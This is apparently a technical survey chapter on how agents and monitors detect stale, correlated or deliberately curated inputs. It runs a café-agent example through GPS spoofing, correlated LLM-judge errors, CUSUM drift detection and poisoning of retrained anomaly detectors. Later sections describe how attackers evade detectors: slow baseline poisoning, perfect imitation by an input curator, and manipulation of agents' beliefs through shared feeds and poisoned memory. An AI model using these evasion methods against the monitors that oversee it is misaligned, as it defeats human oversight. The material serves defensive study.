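If each sensor measures the whole state by itself, the condition reduces to having at least 2k + 1 sensors, the same as for voting. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that no arrangement can recover the state once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Checking the condition can take a lot of computation, because it covers every set of 2k removed sensors. With 20 sensors and three corrupted, there are 38,760 sets of six to check.

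Real sensors are noisy, so the exact result holds only approximately, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) studies what an estimator can still guarantee. The operator also has to know how the system behaves and the maximum number of bad sensors. A shared cause can make the assumed maximum far too low.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the café agent has two sources for a price, and each is stale 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both are stale 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose both depend on the same nightly job, and both go stale when it fails, which happens 8% of the time. Each source's remaining failures have separate causes.

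Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this situation. If the shared cause occurs with probability π, and each source otherwise fails independently with probability α, the chance that all m sources fail is

π + (1 − π) × αᵐ

Here π is 8%, and α has to be 2.2% for each source to be stale 10% of the time overall. The table compares the two cases.

| Number of sources | Chance that all are stale, if independent | Chance that all are stale, with the shared job |
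|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.00% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8.00% |

A second source can expose a stale first source only when the second is current. If the two were independent, the second would catch 90% of the first's stale readings, but because both depend on the same job, it would catch only about 20%. Adding more sources that depend on that job can't bring the chance that all of them are stale at once below 8%.

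The shared job also makes agreement between the two sources much weaker evidence that the price is current. Assuming two stale copies show the same old price, agreement lowers the chance that the price is out of date from 10% to 1.2% if the sources are independent, but only to 8.4% if they share the job. Sources that share the job also disagree less often, 4% of the time instead of 18%, so an operator who judges sources by how well they agree would prefer the worse pair.

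### How language agents lose independence

An agent's sources may depend on the same underlying service even when they have different names and web addresses. Two agents from different companies may call the same search service, and some services answer one customer with a page they stored for another. A supplier's online shop and the status page that reports its outages may run on the same cloud provider, so one failure could freeze both.

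Copied text often makes one source look like several. Suppose the café agent finds the rival's old price of 42 dollars in a trade newsletter, on a comparison site and in a search snippet, all of which took it from the rival's March price list. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this "false corroboration". The paper proposes recording where each item came from and tracing it back to its roots, the sources that derive from nothing else in the record. Two items count as independent only if each has at least one accepted root and they have none in common. The three reports of 42 dollars share one root, so they count as one source.

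This test works only if the record is complete. A newsletter that copied the price without saying so would look like a separate root. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that checks technical claims and estimates independence from indirect signs, such as shared authors, shared institutions and links between citations. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a language model to trace the roots and instructs it to count two reports of the same event as independent if each reporter gathered the information first-hand.

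Passing findings between agents can hide the fact that they share a source. In an experiment with a shared feed, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agents accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. The rate stayed above half even when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

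Searching several collections can still help. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checked claims against Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google, and also searched for evidence for the opposite of each claim. Both steps consistently improved the results. The café agent could search for both "free delivery on 20 cases" and "delivery charge on 20 cases".

### Asking a second model

A second model that reads the same frozen price table will get the same wrong price, no matter how differently it was trained. It can catch mistakes in the first model's reasoning, but different models often make the same mistakes.

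*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

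Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation r between the errors of n judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. A unanimous answer from nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

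Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim from their error rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one test on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0%. In the test itself, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' internal activity.

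Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "delivery on 20 cases is free" and "delivery on 20 cases costs extra". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But a model that consistently relies on the old delivery rule will accept the first claim and reject the second, so this check will usually miss stale beliefs.

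In Chen's experiments, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large panel fails together. Majority votes among three models of unequal quality did worse than the best of the three on average, and by ten percentage points on the harder questions. When the models were about equally good, a mixed panel beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points.

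Results from other fields are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. None of these studies measured staleness, but models trained on much the same web pages probably share outdated facts too.

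Discussion can reduce independence further. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents tend to move towards what the others seem to think, even when the others are wrong. An operator should therefore collect each agent's answer before showing that agent the other answers.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found that outside evidence helped much more than additional opinions. Zhou and Lin changed a number in each of 300 true statements and asked three small models whether the altered statements were true. Of the 214 that a stronger model could recognise as false, the small models unanimously accepted 15.9%. When the models also received a trusted reference text, they unanimously accepted none. Those references directly contradicted the false statements, which made the task easy. On 190 false scientific claims, providing full abstracts as references reduced unanimous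 errors from ten to zero.

### A yacht pulled slowly off course

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter can imitate them and give a receiver a false position, which is known as spoofing. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes a test that Bhatti and Humphreys ran by invitation on a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean in June 2013. They shifted the yacht's reported position sideways by half a metre a second, slowly enough to resemble an ocean current. The crew steered to correct the apparent drift, which took the yacht off its real course. "The ship actually turned and we could all feel it," Humphreys said in UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), but the chart display showed a straight line.

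A ship can check GPS against dead reckoning, which calculates position from heading and speed. Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the voyage's data through a detector that made this comparison every 250 seconds, using a residual test like the one for the cold room. The slow shift took the yacht 200 metres off course, the safety limit in the test, without triggering an alarm. When they increased the shift to two metres a second, the detector raised an alarm before the yacht was 700 metres off course in four of five runs with different test times.

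The detector can't simply run more often, because the false drift over a short interval is too small to stand out. If the interval is too long, though, the ship may already be in danger. For a ship with a limit of three kilometres and one false alarm a month, the best interval was about 100 minutes. Even at that interval, the worst-case attack had a 67% chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected.

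A ship's dead reckoning isn't fully independent of GPS. A compass and a speed log don't measure the current, so the ship usually estimates it from the gap between dead reckoning and GPS. A slow false drift in the GPS position then looks like a current, and the ship corrects for it. A second GPS receiver doesn't help, because it receives the same false signal.

Sources can also stop being independent without anyone noticing. In 1995, the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose and the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, so checking it against dead reckoning would no longer have been an independent test. The crew didn't notice the switch, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off course.

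Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so false radio signals don't affect them, as *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) explains. But they drift, because a constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, this is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Spoofing that shifts the reported position by half a metre a second moves it 30 metres in one minute and 300 metres in ten. After 100 seconds, the sensor's error is larger than the false shift it is supposed to reveal.

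Spoofing is easier to detect when the false position drifts faster. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier inertial check that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of five metres per second, by which time the reported position was about 75 metres off. A check with cheap sensors took three minutes. The paper's own method looks for the small jolts of a rough road in the satellite signal, because a spoofer would struggle to copy them in real time. On ordinary roads, an attacker may be able to choose a false route with turns and curves similar to those of the real one. In *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018) used real and simulated drives in more than ten cities and found that such routes could defeat inertial checks.

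### Two sensors that froze together

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight before its return to Air New Zealand. All seven people on board died. The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which is used to warn of a stall. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving during level flight and stayed in the same position until the crash.

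Both sensors had failed for the same reason. Maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and the water that got in froze at altitude, according to the investigators' final report, as covered in AIN's *A320 Accident Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). The frozen sensors disabled the stall protection, which the crew then tried to test at low speed. The report criticised the crew for improvising the test.

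Voting among three sensors can reject one bad sensor, but here two were bad and outvoted the good one. Testing each sensor for a stuck value wouldn't have depended on the others, although a working sensor may also barely move for a while in smooth, level flight.

The Boeing 737 MAX that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, a system that could automatically push the nose down, relied on only one. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports the Indonesian investigation's finding that the alert for a disagreement between the sensors wasn't correctly enabled. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, according to World of Aviation.

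When two sensors disagree, a system can't tell from their readings alone which one is wrong, but it can respond to the disagreement by stopping if it has a safe way to do so. Similarly, the café agent can hold an order and ask the manager when two sources give different prices.

### Delay, money and honest disagreement

An agent that compares sources has to wait for the slowest one. If each of five sources independently has a 95% chance of answering within a minute, all five will do so only 77% of the time. An agent that goes ahead after three answers will be faster, but a majority vote can then overrule only one bad source instead of two.

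Zhou and Lin's experiment shows the tradeoff between cost and accuracy. The table gives results for 150 true statements and 150 with altered numbers, averaged over ten random selections.

| When the panel gets a reference | False statements accepted | True statements accepted | Model calls with a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 43% | 58% | 0 |
| When the models disagree | 20% | 76% | 420 |
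| When a majority accepts | 0% | 58% | 454 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Checking only disagreements missed every false statement that the models unanimously accepted. Checking accepted statements removed these errors with about half as many calls as checking everything, but 42% of true statements stayed rejected. The model calls cost almost nothing, so the main expense was getting trusted references. References from a simple keyword search were less useful. In a test on scientific claims, they reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21% to 2%, but also reduced that of true claims from 60% to 33%.

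Catching an error costs more when the sources are dependent. If a second price lookup costs 10 cents, catching one stale price costs about $1.10 with the independent sources described earlier and about $5 with sources that share a nightly job. Phoning the supplier could therefore cost less per stale price caught than another web search, even if each call costs several times as much as a search.

Sources can also disagree when none of them is faulty. One site may list prices with tax and another without, or one may have updated an hour earlier. If this happens for 1% of products on a given day, an agent with AutoVend's 1,372 products will get about 14 false alarms a day. Reilly's draft gives an example from June 2015, when the world's clocks added a leap second. Some operators of time servers spread the extra second over a longer period and others didn't, so properly working servers disagreed.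 An operator with four sources could have had two on each side and no majority.

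## How long gradual divergence stays hidden

A gap that grows slowly is at first smaller than the noise in any single comparison, even when the two sources are fully independent. In the café's storeroom, half a case of cups goes missing each day, and the noise in the comparison of ledger and camera has a standard deviation of 5 cases. The gap on the first evening is therefore a tenth of the noise. The agent can still detect the loss by combining comparisons from many evenings. How long this takes depends on how fast the gap grows and which past readings the agent uses as the baseline.

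### A slow trend against a fixed baseline

Suppose a drift raises the average reading by s standard deviations at every step, so that the gap after t steps is s × t. A CUSUM test, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, gains d²/2 on average from a reading when the gap is d standard deviations. At step t it therefore gains s²t²/2. Adding up these gains gives

total evidence ≈ s²t³ / 6

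and the total reaches the alarm threshold b at

t ≈ (6b / s²)^(1/3)

A threshold of 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000, gives a mean time to false alarm of at least about 10,000 steps.

The supplier's daily quotes again start with an average of 40 dollars and a standard deviation of 1 dollar, but this time the average rises slowly while the agent's stored price stays at 40. The last column of the table shows how much more the café has paid by the time of the alarm than the agent expected, if the café buys one case a day.

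| Rise per day | s | Delay | Gap at the alarm | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.01 | 82 days | 0.82 standard deviations (82 cents) | $34 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.001 | 380 days | 0.38 standard deviations (38 cents) | $73 |
| 0.01 cents | 0.0001 | 1,770 days | 0.18 standard deviations (18 cents) | $156 |

A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the gap is smaller when the alarm comes. If the drift is ten times slower, the delay is 4.6 times as long and the gap at the alarm is less than half the size. The total extra cost still more than doubles, because the café pays the smaller excess for much longer.

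Other kinds of harm add up differently. If harm grows with the square of the gap, the total before the alarm is the same at every drift speed, because the evidence that triggers the alarm is half the sum of the squared gaps. If harm begins only above some limit, as when food spoils because a cold room gets too warm, the agent may catch a very slow drift before any damage occurs.

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay in detecting a steady trend. Raising the mean time to false alarm from 10,000 steps to 100 million doubles the threshold, which lengthens the delay by only 26% for a steady trend, although it doubles the delay for a sudden change. In the storeroom, where s is 0.1, the formula gives a delay of about 18 days. By then about nine cases are missing, compared with 30 after the 60 days in which the ledger alone showed nothing.

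These figures are approximations that ignore chance variation in the evidence. They also assume that readings are independent and that the detector knows the original average, the straight-line shape of the trend and its slope. The earlier CUSUM test, tuned to a sudden two-dollar rise, would do worse. Its score wouldn't tend to climb until the price had risen by a dollar, which takes 100 days at one cent a day.

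The operator also has to estimate the original average from past data. With 100 quotes, the estimate has a standard error of 10 cents, more than half of the 18-cent gap in the last row. Reducing the error to 2 cents would take 2,500 quotes.

### Moving baselines follow the drift

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in e-commerce data, describes a common alternative to a fixed baseline. The monitoring system compares a window of the latest readings with the window just before it, and moves both forward together. Ordinary changes and slow drift both stop causing alarms once they have passed through the two windows.

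Take two adjacent windows of 500 readings each, and a drift of 0.0001 standard deviations per step. Each reading in the newer window comes 500 steps after its counterpart in the older one, so the window averages differ by 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 standard deviations. Noise gives that difference a standard error of

√(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063

The expected difference is smaller than its standard error, so most comparisons raise no alarm. A two-sided test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in about 12% of comparisons, and an operator used to a 5% false alarm rate could easily overlook the increase.

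Waiting doesn't help, because the windows always differ by the same 0.05. The readings are one standard deviation from where they started after 10,000 steps and ten after 100,000, but the chance of an alarm is still 12%. With a fixed baseline, the evidence would have reached the threshold after 1,770 steps. If the operator responds to an alarm by resetting the baseline to current readings, the new baseline includes all the drift so far.

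### Fixed anchors, longer windows and seasons

An operator can compare new readings with a fixed set of trusted old ones as well as with the moving baseline. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) combines the two comparisons to look for eavesdroppers on quantum communication links, which use light to share secret keys. A slow drift can go unnoticed against the moving baseline, but comparison with the fixed set eventually reveals it.

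An anchor's drawback is that it also exposes harmless differences. When Chongder emulated 33 links on an IBM quantum processor, using reference data recorded under different operating conditions, every monitor raised alarms on links that had no eavesdropper. When the reference data came from matching conditions, Q-TRACE detected a weak eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no false alarms in the 66 cases without an attack.

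An operator therefore has to replace the anchor when conditions legitimately change, and any undetected drift may then carry over into the new one. The café's operator could reduce this risk by confirming prices with the supplier before saving new reference quotes.

Longer windows can detect slower drift. For two windows of W readings each, the expected difference divided by its standard error is

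s × W^(3/2) / √2

At s = 0.0001, windows of about 1,200 readings raise this ratio to three, which is enough for a fairly reliable alarm. However, the drift must last 2,400 steps before it fills both windows. Long windows also react slowly to sudden changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detection methods, warns that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual change.

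The operator can run tests with several window lengths at once, such as 50, 500 and 5,000 readings. To keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, each test needs a stricter threshold, which delays its alarms somewhat. A slow enough drift will still go undetected, even with the longest window.

Seasonal change is a particular problem for a fixed anchor. If cups cost 50 cents more every winter, a test tuned to a rise of that size will raise an alarm after about 74 days of winter quotes. Comparing each quote with the one from the same day a year earlier removes the seasonal pattern but requires much more data.

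Suppose the price also rises by 0.1 cents a day, or 36.5 cents a year. A month of year-on-year comparisons has a standard error of 26 cents, so the rise is barely distinguishable from noise. A full year of comparisons reduces the error to about 7 cents, which is enough to detect the rise, but the operator needs two years of quotes. If the price rises by only 0.01 cents a day, or less than 4 cents a year, the year-on-year test will probably miss it indefinitely, because the year-old baseline rises too. Comparing every year with one fixed year would eventually reveal the drift, as long as the seasonal pattern doesn't change.

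### Changes that grow and changes that fade

The cube-root formula is one case of a more general result by Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. They study changes that continue to evolve after they begin. Let g(n) be the average evidence that the first n readings after the change provide, if the detector knows how the change evolves. When the mean time to false alarm is at least γ and γ is large, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

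g⁻¹(log γ)

which is the number of readings at which g reaches log γ. For a sudden, constant change, g(n) grows in proportion to n, and the result is the standard CUSUM delay. For a steady trend, g(n) is s²n³/6. For a gap that grows exponentially, the delay increases only with the logarithm of log γ, so even a very strict limit on false alarms adds little.

The result requires the accumulated evidence, g(n), to grow faster than log n. If g(n) equaled log n, it would reach log γ only after γ readings, and a true alarm would take as long as a false one. Changes that grow always meet this condition, but changes that fade may not.

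Suppose the average quote jumps by one dollar and then falls back towards 40. The table shows how long the average evidence takes to reach 9.2 at different rates of fading.

| Gap on day n, in dollars | Evidence reaches 9.2 after |
|---|---|
| 1 (no fading) | 18 days |
| 1 / n^0.2 | 60 days |
| 1 / √n | 55 million days |
| 1 / n | never (the total stays below 0.83) |

With the slower fading in the second row, the gap is still 44 cents when the evidence reaches the threshold. In the third row, the evidence grows only as fast as half of log n, so false alarms, which come about every 10,000 days, would far outnumber the true one. In the last row, a true alarm would be mostly due to chance.

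Missing a fading change does little harm if the price returns to 40 dollars, because the agent's stored price becomes correct again. But the measured gap can also fade while the real one remains. Suppose the baseline is the average of all readings so far, and a permanent shift of 0.1 standard deviations follows 500 normal readings. As shifted readings enter the average, the measured gap shrinks towards zero, so the total evidence approaches 500 × 0.1² / 2 = 2.5 and never reaches 9.2. With an exactly known, fixed baseline, it would reach 9.2 after 1,840 readings.

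To save computation, Liang and colleagues' test searches for the start of a change only within a window of recent data. The shortest possible delay requires a window at least as long as the delay, so a test for the slowest price rise in the first table would have to go back through about 1,770 quotes. In the researchers' simulations of a fading change, windows that were too short made detection considerably slower.

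### When the shape of the drift is unknown

An operator seldom knows in advance how fast a price will drift. One option is to score the evidence for every plausible growth rate and use the highest score. In Liang and colleagues' simulations of exponential growth, this method detected the change nearly as fast as a test given the true rate, provided the window was long enough.

The method was also used to look for new COVID-19 waves in Wayne County, New York City, and Hamilton County, Ohio. The baseline came from the 20 days before 15 June 2021, when case numbers were low and fairly flat. The scores crossed the alarm threshold clearly and persistently around late July. The baseline was short, but infections then grew quickly. A slow drift during those 20 days would have become part of the baseline.

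Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, instead design a single test for the least favourable case. If the operator cares about any price rise of at least 0.1 cents a day, they design the test for a rise of exactly 0.1 cents a day. A faster rise produces stronger evidence, so the test detects it at least as quickly on average. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other test has a shorter worst-case delay. They applied the method to approaching aircraft and to COVID-19 infections, where nobody can specify exactly beforehand how the signal will grow.

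This guarantee may add only a modest delay in detecting faster drift. By the same approximation as before, a CUSUM test designed for a rise of 0.1 cents a day would catch a rise of one cent a day in about 100 days, compared with 82 for a test designed for the faster rise. The guarantee doesn't cover drift slower than the assumed minimum, so the operator has to decide how slow a drift is worth catching.

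### Gradual drift in experiments

Benchmarks generally confirm that gradual changes are harder to detect, although their "gradual" changes are much faster than the slowest ones in the first table. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real data streams. They shuffled each stream to remove existing trends and then introduced a change, either all at once or by mixing in a growing share of altered readings over 500 to 2,500 steps. They ran 50 trials for each stream and type of change.

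One change reordered the data's columns, as if a supplier had swapped the columns for price and pack size. The table shows results for this change as percentages. Recall is the share of changes detected, although repeated alarms for the same change count more than once. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
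| ADWIN | 55 | 10 | 3 |
| CUSUM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SEED | 93 | 87 | 33 |
| GMA | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| ABCD(X) | 96 | 76 | 66 |

ADWIN, which sets its window size automatically, missed most of the gradual changes. SEED's recall fell much less than ADWIN's, but two in three of its alarms were false. GMA detected everything because it raised alarms almost constantly, so a high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The comparison also favoured gradual changes, because detectors had the whole transition to respond, plus the same time they were allowed after an abrupt change.

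Only ABCD(X) in this table monitored the inputs. The other four monitored the errors of a classifier that kept learning from the altered data. The classifier's error rate could therefore recover before a slow detector raised an alarm, much as a moving baseline catches up with a drift. However, ABCD(X) detected nothing when Cerqueira and colleagues changed the correct answers but not the inputs.

Results also depend on what the detector monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that most of the hardest datasets contained gradual drift. On one simulated stream with gradual changes, they paired three detectors with three classifiers. The pairs missed 20% to 80% of the changes, with average delays of 358 to 2,858 readings.

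The shortest average detection delay came from a detector-classifier pair that missed 80% of the changes. The average includes only detected changes, so a detector that catches a few easy ones quickly can look fast. Changing the classifier also raised the average time between one detector's false alarms from 1,408 readings to 238,456, so an operator can't assume a published threshold will suit a different system.

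*Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) reports an average delay of 100 traces in detecting gradual changes, where each trace records one run of a process, such as handling an order. The delay reached 400 traces for the kinds of change that were hardest to detect.

### Little evidence from language agents

Recent tests of stale beliefs in language agents, including those by Ren and Zhang, Yin and Du, and Wu and colleagues, mostly introduce each change all at once. None of these three measures how an agent handles a value that changes slightly every day.

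Other studies use the word "drift" for different problems. *DriftGuard* (2026) tests whether a monitor can identify a misleading or malicious memory before it changes what an agent does. It doesn't measure how long it takes to notice that an accurate memory is slowly becoming outdated. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) discusses gradual changes in an agent's own behaviour that produce no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but describes this figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

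Jiang and colleagues suggest that future systems compare how an agent's stored procedures perform now with how they performed in the past. If an ordering procedure's success rate slipped from 98% to 80% over two years, comparing it with last month's rate could miss the decline, while comparing it with the rate at installation would show all of it. Designers would therefore have to choose between a fixed and a moving baseline, and test the monitor on slow changes as well as sudden ones.

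### An attacker who retrained the baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that anomaly detectors in changing environments need regular retraining, which gives attackers a chance to shift the baseline by inserting misleading data.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector for unusual traffic on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector learned the four main patterns in a week of normal traffic and flagged later traffic that didn't fit them. The researchers simulated an attacker who controlled one node and wanted to flood a route through the network without triggering an alarm.

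During the training week, the attacker added junk traffic along that route, mostly when it was already busy, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

The attacker could do better by spreading the extra traffic over several rounds of retraining. When the volume rose by 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%. Each week's poisoned traffic became part of the next week's baseline. Making the detector learn more patterns didn't solve the problem.

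In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) later built a detector that resisted the poisoning by learning normal patterns with a method less sensitive to extreme data. Retraining remained a weakness in other detectors, however. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes an attack that compromised a periodically retrained detector by feeding it misleading sensor readings.

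*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found a limit to this kind of attack in tests on a neural-network detector. On simulated signals, the attacker couldn't train the detector to accept a large false reading without triggering an alert on either the poisoned data or a clean validation sample. The clean sample is a fixed check on the detector, which may start to reject good readings as it learns to accept bad ones.

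The café's operator could keep a set of verified old quotes and run each retrained detector on them. If a detector flags quotes of around 40 dollars as abnormal, its baseline has moved. A real price rise would also move the baseline, so someone would then have to check the current price with the supplier.

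## When someone chooses what the agent sees

The price-comparison service run by the café's supplier still lists a rival's case of cups at $42, though the price is now $36. A broken cache can cause the same error, but a curator, the person or company that decides what the agent sees, may know the operator's checks and choose inputs that pass them.

### Four kinds of curation

A curator can alter an item, replay an old one, delay a true one or omit a true one. The table shows which checks can miss each of these and which can expose it.

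| What the curator does | Example | Checks it can pass | Checks that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an item | The service changes 36 dollars to 42 | Heartbeats, and age checks if the curator writes the timestamps | The rival's digital signature |
| Replays an old item | The service sends last week's signed price list again | Signatures, drift tests | Expiry dates, fresh random challenges |
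| Delays a true item | The service passes on each signed list 20 hours late | Signatures, drift tests, expiry periods longer than the delay | A copy that arrives sooner by another route |
| Omits a true item | The service leaves the rival out of the comparison | Signatures, expiry dates, canaries | Sequence numbers, complete signed lists, other observers |

Once the rival signs its price lists and the agent requires a valid signature, the service can't change a price without invalidating the signature, but it can still replay, delay or omit lists. Freeze attacks on software updates combine replay with omission, and a short expiry period limits how long they can last.

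### Why no test can detect a perfect imitation

Suppose the café agent learns the rival's prices only from the comparison service. An argument that the agent can't discover the price cut has three premises.

1. **Control.** All of the agent's evidence about the rival's price comes through channels that the curator controls.
2. **Imitation.** The curator can send any given set of inputs with the same probability as an honest service would if the price were still 42 dollars.
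3. **Nothing but inputs.** Whether the agent raises an alarm depends only on what it has received and on chance.

For any test the agent might run,

P(alarm | curated) = sum over all inputs of P(alarm | input) × P(input | curated)

By the imitation premise, P(input | curated) equals P(input | honest) for every input, so P(alarm | curated) equals P(alarm | honest). A test with a 1% false alarm rate therefore has a 1% chance of catching the curator. A better model or test can change P(alarm | input), but that changes both alarm probabilities equally.

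The curator only has to imitate a possible world where the price is still 42 dollars, not the real one, where it is 36. Last week's data may be enough to do this.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved a version of this result for physical systems that follow linear equations. An attack is undetectable if it produces the same readings as a normal system that started in a different state. They constructed such attacks on simulated networks, including one that steals water from a reservoir. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes the extreme case, an attacker who knows the system and can read and change all its commands and sensor readings. This attacker can disturb the system and subtract the effect from the readings, so standard detectors cannot detect the attack.

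A curator who imitates honest inputs almost perfectly is almost as hard to catch as one who imitates them perfectly. The total variation distance between honest and curated inputs is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. A test's chance of catching the curator can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most this distance. If the distance is 5%, a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm catches the curator at most 6% of the time.

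### Where the premises fail

The imitation premise fails if an honest source has a secret that the curator lacks. The rival's signing key is one such secret, and random challenges, hidden canaries and watermarks also rely on secrets. However, a secret protects only the data it is tied to. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that adding a secret test signal to a linear system doesn't expose any attack that was undetectable without it. The signal adds the same response to the readings with or without an attack, so an attack that already produced the same readings as some normal state still does.

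Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replays aren't the worst case a defender has to plan for, because a secret signal exposes them. A signature protects better against alteration because it covers the value itself.

The control premise fails if the agent has even one channel that the curator can't influence, such as a phone call from the café's manager to the rival. The agent would need a majority of good sources to outvote the bad ones, but a single good source is enough to contradict a false price and prompt an investigation.

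The operator still has to choose what to check. Suppose the service lists 200 prices and falsifies one. If the manager checks five at random each day, finding the false one takes 40 days on average. A curator gains most from falsifying prices that decide large orders, so the manager could instead pick the five at random from the 20 prices that decide the largest orders. If the false price is among those 20, the average falls to four days.

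Imitation is also harder to sustain over time, because the curator has to keep what the agent sees consistent. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare static monitors, which check the readings from each moment against one another, with dynamic monitors, which also check how readings change over time. A static monitor can't detect any attack that acts only on the physical process. To avoid detection by a dynamic monitor, an attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the system's equations at every instant.

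Small imperfections can add up over many readings. If the total variation distance is 0.1% for each reading and the readings are independent, the distance for n readings together is at most 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This limit rises from about 1% after ten readings to about 63% after 1,000, so the agent may eventually have a good chance of detecting the curator if its test looks for the right difference.

Some lies are harder to keep consistent than others. A curator hiding missing cups would have to falsify stock counts so that they agree with deliveries, use and the dates when shelves run empty, whereas hiding the rival's price cut only requires changing one number and any page that mentions it.

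Researchers also call attacks "stealthy" when they fall well short of perfect imitation. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that researchers usually define stealth relative to one type of detector, and another type may catch the same attack. An operator who runs different kinds of test may therefore catch an attacker who has studied only one of them.

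### Attackers who know the false-alarm setting

A curator who can't imitate honest data perfectly can still keep the difference small. Suppose a delivery company bills the café every day for fuel, and the honest amount has a standard deviation of 1 dollar. The company pads each bill by the same amount. A CUSUM test, which adds up the evidence for a change, will eventually raise an alarm, and the company wants to take as much as possible before then.

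Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows the detector's mean time to false alarm, γ, and chooses the size of the change to suit it. If the shift is μ standard deviations and the alarm threshold is h, then

mean time to false alarm = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

mean detection delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

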